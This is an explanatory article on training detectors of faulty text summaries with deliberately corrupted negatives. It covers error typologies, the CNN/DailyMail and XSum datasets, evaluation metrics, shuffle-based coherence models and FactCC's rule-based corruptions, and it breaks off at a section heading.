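# Training detectors of bad summaries on deliberately corrupted ones

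## What makes a summary bad, and how a detector is trained and tested

A detector of bad summaries is a machine-learning model that reads a document and its summary and returns a label or a score. Researchers use detectors to compare summarisers, choose the best of several candidate summaries and clean training data. A detector has to learn from examples of bad summaries, but people have judged comparatively few. Since the 2000s, researchers have therefore made bad examples by damaging good text. They swap names, negate verbs, cut or reorder sentences, or have a language model write a false version.

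A synthetic error is one that someone puts into a text on purpose, while a natural error is one that a summariser makes by itself. Synthetic errors take almost no effort to produce, but detectors are needed for natural ones. The important measure is therefore transfer, which is how well a detector trained on synthetic errors performs on natural ones.

The source document is the text that a summary condenses and that a reader checks the summary against. A reference summary comes with a dataset; a person usually wrote it, and researchers treat it as good. A corrupted summary is a text that researchers damaged to use as a negative example. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods* (Cao, 2021) divides summarisers into extractive systems, which copy sentences or phrases from the source document, and abstractive systems, which write new sentences and so have more opportunities to make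 errors.

### Four ways to fail

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had judges rate news summaries on four dimensions. A summary is consistent, or faithful, if the source document supports every statement in it. It is coherent if its sentences follow from one another and build an account of the topic. It is fluent if each sentence is grammatical and correctly capitalized and formatted. Its relevance depends on which content it includes. The part of relevance that matters most for detectors is coverage, which is how much of the source document's important content the summary keeps.

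A summary can fail on one of these and pass the others. Take an invented article:

> Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's swimming pool in March. The council cannot afford the £2 million repair, so on Tuesday it voted to close the pool. The pool will shut on 1 June. School swimming lessons will move to Harwick.

| Summary | Fault |
|---|---|
| Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's pool. The council cannot afford the repair and will close the pool on 1 June. School lessons will move to Harwick. | None |
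| Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's pool. The council cannot afford the repair and will close the pool on 1 July. School lessons will move to Harwick. | Unsupported statement |
| Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's pool. | Missing content |
| School lessons will move to Harwick. The council cannot afford the repair and will close the pool on 1 June. Engineers found cracks in the roof of Marlow Bay's pool. | Poor order |
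| Engineers found cracks roof roof of Marlow Bay's pool. The council cannot afford repair and will closing the pool on 1 June. School lessons will moves to Harwick. | Broken grammar |

The version with the wrong month reads well but would send a family to a locked pool. The truncated version, which stops after mentioning the cracks, is faithful, so a detector that judges only consistency should give it full marks, even though its reader never learns that the pool is closing. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so copying that sentence is enough to satisfy a pure consistency measure.

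Real summarisers produce the same splits. Fabbri and colleagues print one summary, of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, that repeats the word "camera" three times in a row. Experts gave it 5.0 out of 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Another summary of the same story got 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency.

### Consistency, truth and the origin of an error

A summary's consistency depends on whether it agrees with its source document, not on whether it is true. If the pool repair really costs £3 million, a summary that repeats the article's figure of £2 million is consistent but false. Correcting the figure would make the summary true but inconsistent with the article. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, treat the article as the whole "world" when checking a summary. Fact checking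 is a separate task that compares a claim with all available knowledge.

Additions that are true but unsupported by the article are hard to classify. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary correctly gives it as 2016. They would accept such an addition if it is factual and improves the summary, though they concede that the field has no consensus. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) label every unsupported addition inconsistent, because the summarisers of the time mostly got their additions wrong (over 90% of them, by the count of Maynez and colleagues). That reason may not hold for later summarisers, because the more often their additions are true, the more often the strict rule will reject additions that a reader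 would not mind.

Maynez and colleagues also distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic errors, as most later work does. An intrinsic error misuses or wrongly combines information from the source document. For example, one summariser called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the BBC article mentions him as a likely rival for the post. An extrinsic error adds information that the source does not support, as when another summariser called the candidate Nigel. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives another example of an intrinsic error. The source sentence mentions Prince George and says that the duchess will soon give birth, but the summary says that Prince George is due to give birth.

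Pagnoni and colleagues have a finer typology, called FRANK after their dataset. It has seven types, shown here with examples that fit the pool article.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (predicate) error | The verb or relation | The council voted to repair the pool. |
| Entity error | Who or what takes part | Harwick's council voted to close the pool. |
| Circumstance error | Time, place or manner | The pool will shut on Tuesday. |
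| Coreference error | What a pronoun refers to | Engineers found cracks in the roof. On Tuesday they voted to close the pool. |
| Discourse link error | The order or causal link between statements | The council voted to close the pool, and engineers then found cracks in its roof. |
| Out-of-article error | Information absent from the article | Residents protested against the closure. |
| Grammatical error | Grammar so broken that the meaning is lost | The pool afford cracks to Harwick will. |

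Only about 1% of the errors that annotators marked fell outside these types. Coreference and discourse link errors can occur even when every phrase in the summary comes straight from the source document. Luo, Fan and colleagues, in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, cite an article in which goldfish weigh up to 2 kg and koi carp up to 8 kg, and a summary that gives the 8 kg figure for goldfish. Such errors are harder to program than a swapped name or number because they depend on how statements relate to each other.

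### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Most of the evidence about detectors comes from two collections of English news. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, began as a question-answering corpus of articles with bullet-point highlights. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes how it was converted for summarization by joining each story's bullets, in their original order, into a reference summary. According to *Get To The Point* (2017), the average article has 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the average summary has 56, in three or four sentences.

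*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) presents XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's single introductory sentence is removed from the text and used as the reference summary. These summaries are far more abstractive than those in CNN/DailyMail. About 36% of their words do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For two-word sequences, the shares are 83% and about 54%. Copying an article's opening works fairly well on CNN/DailyMail but badly on XSum.

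XSum uses each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so a summariser trained on XSum learns to add information that is missing from its source text. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one factual error in 43% of the machine summaries they collected for CNN/DailyMail and in 92% of those for XSum. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. The XSum summaries had no coreference or discourse link errors because they are one sentence long.

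### The basic detector

In its simplest form a detector is a function *f*(*D*, *S*) that maps a source document *D* and a summary *S* to 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, describe the usual construction. The document and the summary enter the model as one sequence of tokens. An encoder, typically a transformer such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of raw text, turns each token into a vector of numbers that depends on the tokens around it, in both texts. One special token has the job of standing for the whole pair. A linear layer converts its vector into two numbers, *z*₁ for consistent and *z*₀ for inconsistent, and the softmax function converts those into a probability that the summary is consistent:

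*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁))

Training needs pairs with a known label *y*, and a loss that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the model outputs *p* = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the summary is consistent and about 2.30 when it is inconsistent. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss. The user then picks a threshold, and the detector passes every summary whose *p* is above it. A detector of overall quality can skip the threshold and report its score directly.

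Because this construction doesn't define what counts as an error, the model learns whatever separates the examples with *y* = 1 from those with *y* = 0, whether that is a false date or a clumsy phrase left by the corruption.

The task is close to an older one, natural language inference (NLI), which is to determine whether one text, the premise, entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A consistent summary is one that the source document entails. The other two outcomes both count as inconsistent because, as Falke and colleagues note, a summary should not include statements that the source does not confirm. Large NLI datasets exist, so NLI models seemed a promising way to make up for the lack of labelled summaries, but they performed poorly at first. Falke and colleagues gave five such models a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and the best model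 picked the incorrect one 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people.

Laban and colleagues attributed much of the problem to length, since NLI models are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences. They instead score every document sentence against every summary sentence, keep the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and average the results. In their worked example, the sentences of a three-sentence summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence. An NLI model given the whole document and summary at once scored the summary 0.91, failing to detect the unsupported sentence.

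### Why labels are scarce, and what corruption assumes

Falke and colleagues paid each crowd worker $0.20 per summary and found that agreement with experts levelled off only at nine workers, so one reliable label cost $1.80. At that rate, it would cost $1.8 million to label a million examples, the size of the training set generated by rules for the detector FactCC. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues introduced FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). They tried crowdsourcing for their test data but gave it up because the workers disagreed too much.

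Disagreement between annotators is harder to fix. Researchers measure agreement with coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha and kappa, which are 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) got alphas between 0.04 and 0.30, depending on the dataset and the rating scale. Workers who ranked the same XSum summaries again a week later changed their ranking 39% of the time. The three experts who worked for Fabbri and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.41 in a first round and 0.71 after a second, in which they could see one another's scores. Crowd workers' average ratings of the same summaries had a correlation of about zero with the experts' ratings. The multilingual study *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) still found agreement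 of about zero on the four SummEval dimensions in earlier trials, after which the researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

Careful design can make human labels more reliable. Pagnoni and colleagues asked workers about one sentence at a time, after training them and making them pass a test. Agreement among the workers reached a kappa of 0.58, and their majority vote agreed with an expert at 0.86 on a small sample. The study produced 2,250 labelled summaries, which is plenty for testing a detector but few for training one.

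Corrupted text avoids these problems because whoever plants an error already knows the label. Goyal and Durrett point out that this method makes three assumptions. First, the corruption must make the text false, which sometimes doesn't happen. Replacing "the council" with "Marlow Bay" in the pool summary leaves it true, since the town still cannot afford the repair. Second, the reference summaries used as good examples must be good. But Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the XSum reference summaries they checked, and the experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study rated CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries lower for consistency (4.47 out of 5) than the output of the summariser BART (4.94). Third, the planted errors must resemble natural ones closely enough for the training to carry over. Most of the later argument is about this third assumption.

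### The SummaC benchmark and balanced accuracy

Laban and colleagues built a benchmark to test detectors on natural errors. They converted six human-labelled datasets to one format, in which each summary is labelled either consistent or inconsistent. The benchmark and their NLI-based detectors are both called SummaC.

| Part | Articles from | Summaries in test set | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
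| CoGenSumm | CNN/DailyMail | 400 | 49.8 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2 |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | 634 | 6.6 |
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 503 | 85.0 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 850 | 90.6 |
| FRANK | both | 1,575 | 33.2 |

The percentages are not fully comparable. SummEval summaries count as consistent only if all three experts gave the top score. Polytope counts omission as an accuracy error, so a faithful summary that leaves something out can count as inconsistent. The CoGenSumm figure matches the validation part of that dataset, but Luo and colleagues counted 78.0% in the test part.

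With shares this lopsided, plain accuracy misleads. Suppose a test set has 100 summaries, 90 consistent and 10 inconsistent. A detector that passes everything is right 90% of the time and useless. Another passes 72 of the 90 consistent summaries and flags 7 of the 10 inconsistent ones, for a plain accuracy of 79%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (consistent summaries passed / all consistent + inconsistent summaries flagged / all inconsistent)

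The detector that passes everything now gets ½ × (1.00 + 0.00) = 50%, the same as guessing, and the other detector gets ½ × (0.80 + 0.70) = 75%. But with only ten inconsistent summaries, catching one more raises the score by five points, so small differences in score on an unbalanced set mean little.

Laban and colleagues also choose a separate threshold for each of the six parts, using labelled validation data from that part. Balanced accuracy on this benchmark therefore describes a detector whose threshold has already been tuned on a few hundred natural examples of the same kind. The detector may do worse on new material with a fixed threshold.

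### Rank correlation

Where people have given graded ratings, researchers instead check whether the detector ranks summaries in the same order as people do. Suppose four summaries have human ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a detector scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The detector has swapped the middle two. Kendall's tau compares every pair of summaries. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items, which gives 0.8 here. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and neither needs a threshold. Real values are much lower. On XSum summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that an NLI model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness. The correlation was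 0.20 for ROUGE-1, the standard count of words that a summary shares with its reference summary.

A detector's test results depend on whether it is ranking summarisers or individual summaries. Fabbri and colleagues compute tau over summarisers, using each one's average score, and averaging removes much of the noise. In one XSum experiment by Tang and colleagues, the annotators' alpha for individual summaries was only 0.22, but when the annotators were split into two halves, the halves' rankings of the summarisers had a correlation of 0.93. A detector can therefore rank summarisers well but be poor at catching individual bad summaries.

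Pooling datasets can also inflate the correlation between a detector's scores and human ratings. Summaries for XSum are wrong far more often than summaries for CNN/DailyMail, so a detector that gave low scores to anything in XSum's style would correlate with human ratings without finding any errors. Pagnoni and colleagues guard against this with partial correlations, which remove the influence of the dataset and the summariser.

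## Reordered sentences as the first artificial negatives, 2005 to 2022

The earliest artificial negatives were texts with their sentences shuffled. Shuffling is easy and works on any document, and it mostly damages coherence because it leaves the sentences themselves unchanged. The resulting detectors measure only coherence, so they don't need the source document. Researchers who train them assume that the author's original order is coherent and that a random order is incoherent in much the same way as bad writing.

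### The entity grid

According to Centering Theory and related work in linguistics, a coherent text keeps returning to the same people and things, and tends to mention the important ones as subjects. Barzilay and Lapata's *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008, after a shorter version in 2005) made this idea computable with an entity grid. The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing the text mentions. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if an object, X if it has another role, and a dash if it is absent.

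Here is the grid for an invented text of three sentences:

| Original order | Council | Engineer | Crack | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council hired an engineer. | S | O | – | – |
| The engineer found a crack. | – | S | O | – |
| The crack threatened the roof. | – | – | S | O |

Reversing the sentences gives one of the five possible permutations:

| Reversed order | Council | Engineer | Crack | Roof |
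|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crack threatened the roof. | – | – | S | O |
| The engineer found a crack. | – | S | O | – |
| The council hired an engineer. | S | O | – | – |

Each grid has eight transitions from one cell to the next down its columns. In the original, the engineer and the crack each first appear as an object and then as the subject of the next sentence, so two of the eight transitions are O to S.

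| Transition | Share in original | Share in reversed text |
|---|---|---|
| O to S | 0.25 | 0 |
| S to – | 0.25 | 0 |
| – to O | 0.25 | 0 |
| S to O | 0 | 0.25 |
| O to – | 0 | 0.25 |
| – to S | 0 | 0.25 |
| – to – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These shares, with zeros for the nine transitions that occur in neither text, form a vector Φ(*x*) that describes the text *x*. The ranker multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score *w* · Φ(*x*). For every original *x* and permutation *x*′ in the training data, the original should score higher:

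*w* · (Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*′)) > 0

A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, searches for weights that violate as few of these conditions as possible. If the weights were 2 for O to S, −1 for S to O and 0 for everything else, the original above would score 0.5 and the reversed text −0.25.

Barzilay and Lapata trained one ranker on 100 news reports about earthquakes and another on 100 official reports of aviation accidents, with up to 20 permutations of each report's sentences. On new reports of the same kind, the earthquake ranker scored the original above its permutation in 87.2% of pairs and the accident ranker in 90.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when the earthquake ranker was tested on accidents, and to 69.7% when the accident ranker was tested on earthquakes. Each ranker had evidently learned patterns specific to its genre as well as coherence, although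 the grid contains no words.

Barzilay and Lapata then collected real summaries of 16 groups of news articles, some written by people and some by five automatic summarisers, and 177 volunteers rated them for coherence from 1 to 7. The best grid ranker put 83.8% of 80 test pairs in the same order as the human ratings. It had been retrained on rated summaries, so this result doesn't show whether a ranker trained on shuffled text would work on real summaries. Barzilay and Lapata conceded that shuffling only partly reproduces the faults of machine summaries, such as pronouns with nothing to refer to and sentences on unrelated topics.

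### The shuffle test and its block version

The shuffle test became the standard benchmark for coherence models. A model must tell an original text, usually a *Wall Street Journal* article, from a copy with its sentences reordered. Accuracy rose as models grew, and *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) suggested that the problem might be fully solved. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer RoBERTa-large on shuffled articles and reached 97.8% accuracy after less than ten minutes of training.

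They took this as a bad sign, because they thought the model had probably learned to recognise shuffling, which is easier than recognising incoherence. They proposed using the test only on models never trained on shuffled text. A language model such as GPT-2 qualifies, because it can be tested using the probability it assigns to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and the less probable version counts as the shuffled one.

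They also made the test harder by moving blocks of consecutive sentences instead of single ones. A 20-sentence article has 19 pairs of adjacent sentences. A full shuffle breaks about 18 of them on average, whereas reordering four blocks of five sentences breaks at most three.

| Sentences per block | People, *Wall Street Journal* (%) | GPT-2, *Wall Street Journal* (%) | GPT-2, legal texts (%) | GPT-2, Reddit posts (%) | GPT-2, mean (%) |
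|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 | 77.9 |

The mean falls by almost 17 points, mostly because of the Reddit posts, where GPT-2 scores close to chance. People took the test only on the newspaper articles, where the gap between them and GPT-2 is about nine points at five sentences per block. GPT-2 was not trained on shuffled text for these tests. Laban and colleagues did not report how their fine-tuned RoBERTa performed on shuffled blocks, or whether its scores agreed with human ratings of coherence.

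### Two tests of transfer

In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) tested five coherence models trained on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles on machine output. For translation, each model had to score the human translation above the machine translation in 20,680 pairs. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of abstractive summaries, and for extractive summaries the researchers reused Barzilay and Lapata's ratings. They measured the models' agreement with people using AC1, a coefficient similar to kappa.

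| Model | Shuffle test (%) | Translation (%) | Agreement, abstractive summaries | Agreement, extractive summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Neural entity grid with word meanings | 88.5 | 49.3 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Transferable model | 91.8 | 48.7 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Unified model | 93.2 | 43.4 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

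The model with the best score on shuffled text had the worst scores on translations and extractive summaries. The abstractive figures come from only ten articles, so small differences among them mean little, but the translation set is large, and every model scored near or below chance on it.

Mohiuddin and colleagues then retrained the models with real machine translations as negatives. The unified model's score rose from 43.4% to 77.4%, which suggests that its design was not the main reason for the earlier low score. But two of the simpler models got slightly worse. A model can also tell human from machine translations by clumsy phrasing, which has little to do with coherence.

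The second test, in Steen and Markert's *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022), focused on summaries and used the expert coherence ratings in SummEval, which cover 17 summarisers and 100 articles. Steen and Markert first showed that counting the capital letters in each summary ranked the summarisers well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.42 against the experts' ranking, because only three of the summarisers produced capitals. They therefore also computed tau among summaries by the same summariser, where shortcuts like this don't help.

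The first four measures in this table were trained on shuffled CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. GRUEN is a set of hand-built checks for grammar, repetition and focus.

| Measure | Shuffled reference summaries identified (%) | Pairs of real summaries ranked correctly (%) | Tau within one summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 92.9 | 71 | 0.26 |
| Graph-based neural model | 83.8 | 55 | 0.08 |
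| Unified model | 80.3 | 53 | 0.04 |
| Neural entity grid | 52.4 | 47 | −0.07 |
| GRUEN | 50.4 | 63 | 0.18 |
| Least consistent human expert | not tested | 77 | 0.75 |

Training on shuffled text can therefore transfer to real summaries. The RoBERTa classifier, the kind of model Laban and colleagues had distrusted, did better than the other measures on individual summaries, although its tau of 0.26 is far below the human figure. The graph-based and unified models solve most of the shuffle test but are close to useless on real summaries. GRUEN cannot recognise a shuffled summary at all, yet it beats both models on real summaries, mainly because its checks for grammar and repetition happen to separate good summarisers from bad ones.

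Steen and Markert traced part of the difference to the training loss. The graph-based and unified models learn by ranking, so they only compare a text with its own permutation, which has the same words and length. This training does not make the scores of different texts comparable. The RoBERTa classifier is trained to label each text as shuffled or not, which pushes the scores of all originals above those of all shuffled texts. When Steen and Markert compared intact summaries with shuffled summaries of other articles, the classifier stayed accurate whatever the difference in length. The graph-based model scored the longer text higher, even when it was the shuffled one.

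The entity grids failed because they often contained almost nothing to learn from. In 29% of CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, no two sentences mention the same entity in the same words.

### What a shuffle leaves out

A full shuffle breaks nearly every link between consecutive sentences, and a detector can succeed by noticing any one of the breaks. A real summary usually has most of its links intact. Detection gets harder when fewer links are broken, as GPT-2's decline on the block test shows.

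Shuffling also damages a text in different ways from a summariser. A summariser may leave out the sentence that introduces a person, so that "she" or "the engineer" refers to nobody, whereas shuffling only moves that sentence. Shuffling cannot produce repetition either, because it never adds a sentence. The mismatch is extreme in machine translation. As Mohiuddin and colleagues point out, most systems translate one sentence at a time, so two translations of a document have their sentences in the same order, and any difference in coherence must come from something other than order.

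In *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), crowd workers marked errors in 150 machine summaries of books and films. The summaries averaged 35 to 40 sentences. Most of the coherence errors were characters who appeared without introduction, references to events or objects that the summary had not mentioned, and abrupt changes of scene.

They then built synthetic errors to match. One method deletes the sentence that first mentions an entity, so that a later mention has nothing to refer to. Another replaces the next sentence with a later one from the same summary, which imitates a sudden change of scene. They trained the same model, T5-Large, on each kind of synthetic error and on the crowd workers' labels, and set the thresholds so that 70% of flagged sentences contained an error.

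| Training data | Training examples | Share of natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted first mentions | 6,000 | 0.43 |
| Replaced next sentences | 3,800 | 0.27 |
| Human labels | 4,200 | 0.70 to 0.73 |

The three training sets are similar in size, so quantity does not explain the gap. The human labels had the advantage of coming from the same summarisers as the test data. The deletion method found 61% of the unintroduced characters, the error it was designed for, and 47% of the abrupt scene changes. Corruption that imitates a natural error seems to help detect that error, but here the method still missed more than half of all errors.

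### Harder and more local reorderings

Three of the four researchers behind *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* soon argued that shuffling could work better than their own results implied. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, compared each original *x*⁺ with five permutations *x*ⱼ⁻ at once. If *f* is the model's score and *m* a fixed margin, the loss is

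*L* = −log [ exp(*f*(*x*⁺)) / (exp(*f*(*x*⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(*f*(*x*ⱼ⁻) − *m*)) ]

The loss is small only when the original scores well above all five. In a further version, they drew 50 permutations of each article, scored them with the model as trained so far, and kept the five highest-scoring ones, so the negatives became harder as the model improved. Training on these alone was unstable, so they added a second, slowly changing copy of the model.

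On 12,000 pairs of SummEval summaries, the older unified model agreed with the experts 46.3% of the time. XLNet, a large pretrained transformer, reached 64.8% with ordinary pairwise training on shuffles, 66.9% with five negatives and 67.2% with the hard negatives. Most of this 21-point gain came from fine-tuning a stronger pretrained model, and only 2.4 points came from using more and harder permutations.

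Jwalapuram and colleagues also compared shuffling with replacing one sentence with a similar one from a different document. With CNN articles as training data, shuffling scored 66.6% on SummEval and replacement scored 57.9%. Replacement did slightly better on stories written by language models. A plausible reason is that summaries of the same article share most of their content, while freely written stories can go off topic.

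There is less evidence for local reordering. *A Unified Neural Coherence Model* (2019) introduced a task in which the shuffled text differs from the original only within one to three windows of three sentences. Models trained on full shuffles did poorly on it. When Mohiuddin and colleagues trained all five of their models on these locally shuffled texts, the unified model reached 77.1% and the three entity grids stayed below 60%. For translations and summaries, however, they used only the versions trained on full shuffles, so their results don't show whether training on local reordering transfers any better.

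Other researchers combine reordering with other kinds of damage, as in the general quality detectors LS-Score and UniEval. *CoUDA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,000 shuffled texts and 10,889 in which a model replaced one sentence. The model saw only the text before that sentence or only the text after it, so its replacement tended to fit one side and clash with the other. The resulting detector had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the experts' coherence ratings on SummEval, compared with 0.58 for a GPT-4-based judge and 0.45 for the shuffle-only model of Jwalapuram and colleagues, retrained on the same source texts. The replaced sentences may not explain all of the improvement, because Zhu and colleagues also trained a classifier instead of a ranker and scored neighbouring sentences separately. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023)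 likewise reports that training on several coherence tasks together worked better than training on each alone.

Reordered text is still in use. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) describes shuffled and inserted sentences as common training material for coherence metrics, but warns that good scores on such tasks may not carry over. Several recent papers use shuffling to check a measure. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) tests whether a model scores a story above a shuffled version, and *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) runs the test without fine-tuning, as Laban and colleagues recommended. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), a measure that uses a language model's internal representations responds more strongly as texts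 are shuffled more, while a comparison of word counts stays near zero.

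## Rule-based corruption of facts: FactCC, 2019 to 2020

Shuffling leaves every sentence intact, so a detector trained on shuffled text cannot learn to notice a wrong name or date. In October 2019 Kryściński and colleagues released FactCC, a detector of such errors. They trained it on about a million sentences, half of which a program had falsified using simple rules. Other teams soon borrowed the rules or used FactCC to score their own summarisers.

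Kryściński and colleagues chose the rules after studying the output of recent summarisers. Most of the factual errors were wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while false negations and common-sense errors were rarer. Earlier work had found that summarisers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages. Changing one detail in a single sentence therefore seemed a reasonable way to imitate a bad summary.

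### Making the training data

The program needs only a collection of source documents. For each document it does the following:

1. It picks one sentence at random and stores it, together with the whole document, as a positive example.
2. It paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, which means translating it into another language and then back into English. It stores the paraphrase as another positive.
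3. It applies each of its corruptions to every positive, including the paraphrases, and stores the results as negatives.
4. It adds noise to positives and negatives alike by doubling or deleting random words.

A sentence copied from the source document is certain to be consistent with it, unlike a reference summary. However, every positive example is then a copy or close paraphrase of one source sentence, whereas a real summary sentence may combine facts from several.

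Kryściński and colleagues back-translated sentences through French, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian with Google's translation service. An entity swap replaces a name in the sentence with another name from the document, and a number swap does the same with numbers and dates, though their released code has a separate rule for dates. Both swaps use a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names, dates and numbers, on the sentence and the document. A pronoun swap exchanges one pronoun for another of the same grammatical kind, such as "her" for "his". Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "will", or removes the "not" if one is already there.

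Take an invented passage:

> Ellen Marsh opened a bakery in Harwick in 1998. Marsh will close her shop on 3 May, and 14 people will lose their jobs. Tom Reeve, who runs 6 bakeries in Leeds, has offered to hire them.

If the program picks the second sentence, the operations could produce these examples:

| Operation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marsh will close her shop on 3 May, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Consistent |
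| Back-translation | On 3 May Marsh will shut her shop, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Consistent |
| Entity swap | Tom Reeve will close her shop on 3 May, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Marsh will close her shop on 3 May, and 6 people will lose their jobs. | Inconsistent |
| Date swap | Marsh will close her shop on 1998, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Inconsistent |
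| Pronoun swap | Marsh will close his shop on 3 May, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Marsh will not close her shop on 3 May, and 14 people will lose their jobs. | Inconsistent |
| Noise only | Marsh will will close her shop on 3 May, and 14 people lose their jobs. | Consistent |

Because the new names and numbers come from the same article, a detector cannot succeed just by checking whether they appear there. But some swaps produce phrases, such as "on 1998", that are easy to reject without reading the article. The entity swap can also produce such phrases, because it treats people, places and institutions as one group. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, it turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

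### Wrong labels

Suppose the entity swap replaces "Marsh" with "Ellen Marsh". The rule requires only that the two names differ as text, so the program labels the new sentence inconsistent even though it is still true. Training will then penalise the detector for a correct answer. This breaks the assumption, which Goyal and Durrett identified, that corruption makes a text false.

Positive examples can be mislabeled too. If the noise deletes "not" from a sentence, the sentence becomes false but keeps its positive label. Back-translation can also shift the meaning. In Kryściński and colleagues' example paraphrase, it turns "the picture" released by a US attorney's office into "photos".

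The FactCC paper did not measure how often its labels were wrong, but a later study of Japanese news suggests that such errors can be common. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) falsified articles by replacing names, or by replacing other words with their opposites. They then had a language model discard replacements that meant the same as the original, such as a second Japanese word for Europe. This removed about 20% of the generated data. They also tried replacing words with related ones, but dropped this rule because the text too often stayed true. The rate for FactCC may differ because it took replacement names from the article, while Iwamoto and colleagues took theirs from a language model.

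### The classifier and FactCCX

The program produced 1,003,355 examples from CNN/DailyMail articles, 50.2% of them negative. FactCC is the basic detector described earlier, built on the smaller of the two standard BERT models, with 110 million parameters. It reads the whole document with one summary sentence at a time, because the evidence for a sentence may be spread over the article. Kryściński and colleagues reported in the 2020 version of their paper that training took 23 hours on average on eight graphics processors. They saved the model at several points and kept the version that did best on 931 hand-labelled sentences from real summarisers. Natural errors therefore helped to select the final model, although it never trained on them.

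A variant called FactCCX is also trained to mark the evidence in the document and the error, if there is one, in the summary sentence. It has extra outputs that predict the first and last token of each of these stretches of text. The program that creates the synthetic errors records where each sentence came from and which words it changed, so people don't have to mark the stretches by hand, as they would for natural errors.

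One of the test articles reports that the musician B.B. King had left hospital. Angela Moore, his daughter's publicist, said he was at home with his grandchildren. A summariser wrote that "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". FactCCX correctly flagged this sentence, which contains the kind of error that an entity swap produces.

### Results on real summaries

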